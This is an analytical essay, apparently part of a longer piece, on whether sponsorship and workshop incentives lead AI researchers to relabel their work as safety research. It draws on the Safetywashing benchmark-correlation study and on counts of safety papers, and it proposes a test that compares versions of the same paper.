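After 2022, some sponsors continued to reward particular subjects. At the AI4GOOD workshop, the Cooperative AI Foundation funded a prize for the best paper on cooperative AI and travel support for authors whose accepted papers were on that theme. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can coordinate, negotiate and resolve conflicts with one another and with people. An author with a game theory paper on negotiation could probably enter by changing only the introduction.

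Travel support can matter more than a prize. The toy author was going to the conference anyway, but a grant lets a student who can't afford the trip attend. The offer was limited, and the organisers told applicants who had heard nothing to look for funding elsewhere. They also had a separate travel fund for under-represented groups, and that fund didn't depend on the subject of the paper.

The workshop had a second special theme, AI for civic discourse, with no prize or travel money of its own. If the organisers published the number of submissions to each theme over several years, readers could see whether the sponsored theme grew faster. One year's figures would not be enough, because cooperative AI may simply have more researchers.

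Sponsors have their own reasons to use the label. The organisers advertised sponsorship "with PR benefits", so a company could pay to have its name beside the words "trustworthy" and "good".

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that private money dominates AI research and encourages researchers to exaggerate how new and fast their work is and to play down concerns about safety and reliability. A company-funded group may therefore have a reason to say less about safety, while a group applying to a foundation that worries about AI risk may have a reason to say more.

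### What organisers gain

Organisers get a public role, a reason to contact well-known speakers, and a few free places at the conference. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* for 2027 offers four per workshop. The role seems popular, since AI4GOOD had 16 organisers at ICML and Lock-LLM had 12, including five students.

Conference chairs have begun to limit the number of organisers per workshop and proposals per person. NeurIPS set the limits at eight and two for 2026 and found five breaches. ICLR adopted the same limits for 2027 and counts advisers and student volunteers towards the eight. It also limits invited speakers to two proposals each.

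These caps make it harder for one group to submit the same idea under several titles. They also make each proposal matter more, so an organiser with only two attempts has a reason to choose titles that the chairs will like. In 2026 the fashionable word was "agentic", and a version of it appeared in the titles of 60 or more ICML proposals, about a quarter of the total. Neu and Paquette found that many of these proposals overlapped in their aims and invited speakers.

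Following the fashion did not improve a proposal's chances. Eight of the 43 titles on ICML's published list contain "agent", "agents" or "agentic". Even if all eight came from those 60 proposals, their acceptance rate was at most about 13%, compared with about 19% for the rest. Because the chairs balanced topics, proposals with a popular label mostly faced more competition. ICML similarly warned organisers that "AI Safety" would not make a proposal stand out.

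The surge shows that organisers follow fashion, but not that fashion leads them to choose safety topics. The NeurIPS list for December 2026 has 23 titles with a form of "agent" and ten with one of the four safety words, and two titles have both. An organiser who only wanted a fashionable title would have chosen agents. A few titles did gain a safety word without a clear change of subject. For example, the XAI4Science workshop added "Trust" to its subtitle between 2025 and 2026.

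### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), the best-known attempt to measure misleading safety claims, tests whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model, get a better safety score and present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

They calculated a single capability score for each model from 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, reasoning and medical questions. This score is the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination along which models differ most. It explained 70.8% of the variation among the 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of 100% means the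 rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative value means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Coping with altered text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
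| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. Using training compute instead of capability scores gave similar results.

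One of their examples, calibration, shows how this happens. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration for which lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09, and one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be fair for comparing calibration methods on the same model, but it is misleading when used to compare different models.

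Two researchers could both call their robustness papers safety research even if one of them had mostly measured accuracy. Among image classifiers, scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Resistance to small changes designed to fool the model had a correlation of −41.8%.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing. People assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want to appeal to grantmakers. The third is closest to the incentive for workshop authors, but the paper has no data on how common any of them is. Its clearest example comes from a company, Google DeepMind, which reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a contrast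 to the real test.

The study covers benchmarks, so it can't show that any author changed the wording of a paper. A safety gain can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, but such a gain would probably have come with ordinary progress. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, anomaly detection and trojans, three subjects that the 2022 safety workshop had promoted but that lacked established benchmarks.

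Several of the study's authors, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety. The center had paid for the 2022 prizes, which rewarded authors for explaining their work in terms of existential risk, and the study later warned about researchers who frame their work to please funders. The study also criticised Hendrycks's own ETHICS benchmark.

### Later work on safety benchmarks

Later studies support the concern but make the correlations look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. On R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, the link with capability depended on the scoring rule. The correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 for one measure of accuracy and 0.16 for accuracy on harmless records alone. The second figure had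 been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Always answering "unsafe" got a better headline score than five of the 21 models.

An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks also disappeared when the number of models rose from seven to 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better, but a different selection could still change their individual percentages considerably.

Benchmarks for the same safety property also disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models similarly, while correlations among benchmarks for refusal, for unsafe content detection or for bias were often near or below zero. The paper warns that low correlations don't prove the tests are bad, because a concept like bias has many sides. But the disagreement gives authors more freedom to choose a test on which their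 method looks safe.

The negative correlations in the Safetywashing study fit Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier point that more capable models are not necessarily safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 could be judged worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several agent benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

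Some developers of safety benchmarks have doubts too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who worked in industry, thought companies often publish benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign. Another feared that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety. Five interviews are too few to show how common either view is, and both views concern companies more than academic authors.

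### Counting safety papers

Another approach is to count how often authors present papers as safety research. In Silva and Oduro's sample, the number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The share of safety papers grew most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. In 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

Silva and Oduro also checked how central safety was to each paper. A language model first picked out 3,172 papers that seemed to be about safety, and a second pass removed 990 of them, mostly because safety was only a side note. The share of papers that passed the check stayed below the share first picked out by about the same margin every year, while safety as a whole grew 13-fold. If more and more authors had been adding passing remarks about safety, that gap should have widened.

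This is evidence against superficial relabelling at the main conferences, but not against thorough relabelling. The language model saw only titles and abstracts, so an author who rewrote the whole abstract around safety would have passed. The check was also the study's least reliable step. A second model agreed with it on 85% of papers, but the two would often have agreed by chance.

Silva and Oduro's definition of safety also excludes some of the papers whose authors were most likely to adopt safety language. They put the robustness of ordinary image classifiers in a separate category for reliability, and most work on privacy under ethics. Merely adding safety terms to a paper on the robustness of such classifiers should therefore not have increased the safety count.

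The number of papers counted as safety depends heavily on the definition. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in their data that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety under a broader definition. Silva and Oduro classified only 27% of these as safety, and put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety words in another sense, for example for learning methods that avoid risky actions. A high count of safety words can therefore come from an old technical meaning as easily as from a new label.

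Roytburg and Miller's own figures are also ambiguous. Only 9.5% of the papers they analysed used both safety and ethics terms, but about half of the authors did. Many researchers evidently change vocabulary from one paper to the next, perhaps to suit different venues or perhaps just because they work on more than one subject.

### Rival explanations

Another possible explanation for the growth in safety papers is that chatbots gave researchers something new to study. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the share of safety papers rose fastest between the conferences of 2023 and 2024, when work begun after its release could have been published. According to Silva and Oduro, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, driven by red teaming, alignment training and safeguards.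 Much of this research could not have existed before there were chatbots to attack, so it was not just old research relabelled as safety.

Chatbots can't explain all of the growth, because it began earlier. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that the number of publications had increased since 2016. Many covered safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must avoid dangerous actions while it learns.

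Changes in funders' priorities are harder to assess. If grants for work on catastrophic risk had driven the growth, papers on that risk should have become common. Silva and Oduro found only 28 in six years, or 1.3% of safety papers, on four of the subjects closest to it: control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. But funders also support interpretability, which accounted for 761 papers, and abstracts don't show who paid for the work. A better test would use the acknowledgements, where authors name their funders.

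Authors may also have come to share the concern. Many people who worked on attacks before 2022 saw millions of people start to use systems they knew were fragile. But the abstracts give this explanation little support. About 37% of the safety papers described no harm, and the share that mentioned harm to people was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25. Abstracts are short and mostly report results, so authors may care about harm without mentioning it there.

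The arrival of chatbots is the best-supported main cause, because it fits both the timing and the change of subject. More than one explanation can also apply. A robustness researcher might have moved to jailbreaks because chatbots had appeared, won a grant because funders were interested, and become more worried along the way. Relabelling for workshops probably played a small part in the growth at main conferences, since a poster is worth little and requires only slight rewording.

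### A test that follows one paper

The most direct test would compare versions of the same paper. Researchers often post a preprint, present a shorter version at a workshop, and later publish the work at a conference. The experiments stay largely the same, so changes in the wording are easier to interpret than differences between papers. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | From preprint to workshop | From workshop to conference |
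|---|---|---|
| Relabelling for the workshop | More safety terms | Fewer again |
| Chatbots became available | Little change | Little change |
| Funders' priorities changed | More only if a new grant begins | Terms stay |
| Authors came to share the concern | Perhaps more | Terms stay |

Comparing preprints with workshop versions requires a control group, because authors revise papers for other workshops too. Suppose abstracts at safety workshops went from two safety terms in the preprint to six in the workshop version, while those at other workshops went from two to three. Three of the four added terms would then be associated with the safety workshop. Readers who don't know which version is which should also judge whether the question or methods changed, because a word count doesn't measure changes in the research.

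The study should use only preprints posted before the call for papers, because later ones may already have been written for the workshop. Workshop versions are shorter, and the space limit alone could raise or lower the number of safety terms. Comparing only titles, abstracts and first paragraphs would reduce this problem.

Lock-LLM would be a good place to start looking for relabelling, because it accepted papers from that year's main conference and checked them only for relevance. Their authors had already written the conference version and had a clear reason to stress security when submitting to the workshop. Data for ICLR 2027 should be easier to collect, since ICLR requires organisers to make all accepted workshop papers public by 26 February. Rejected papers would still be missing, and they may include the clumsiest attempts at relabelling.
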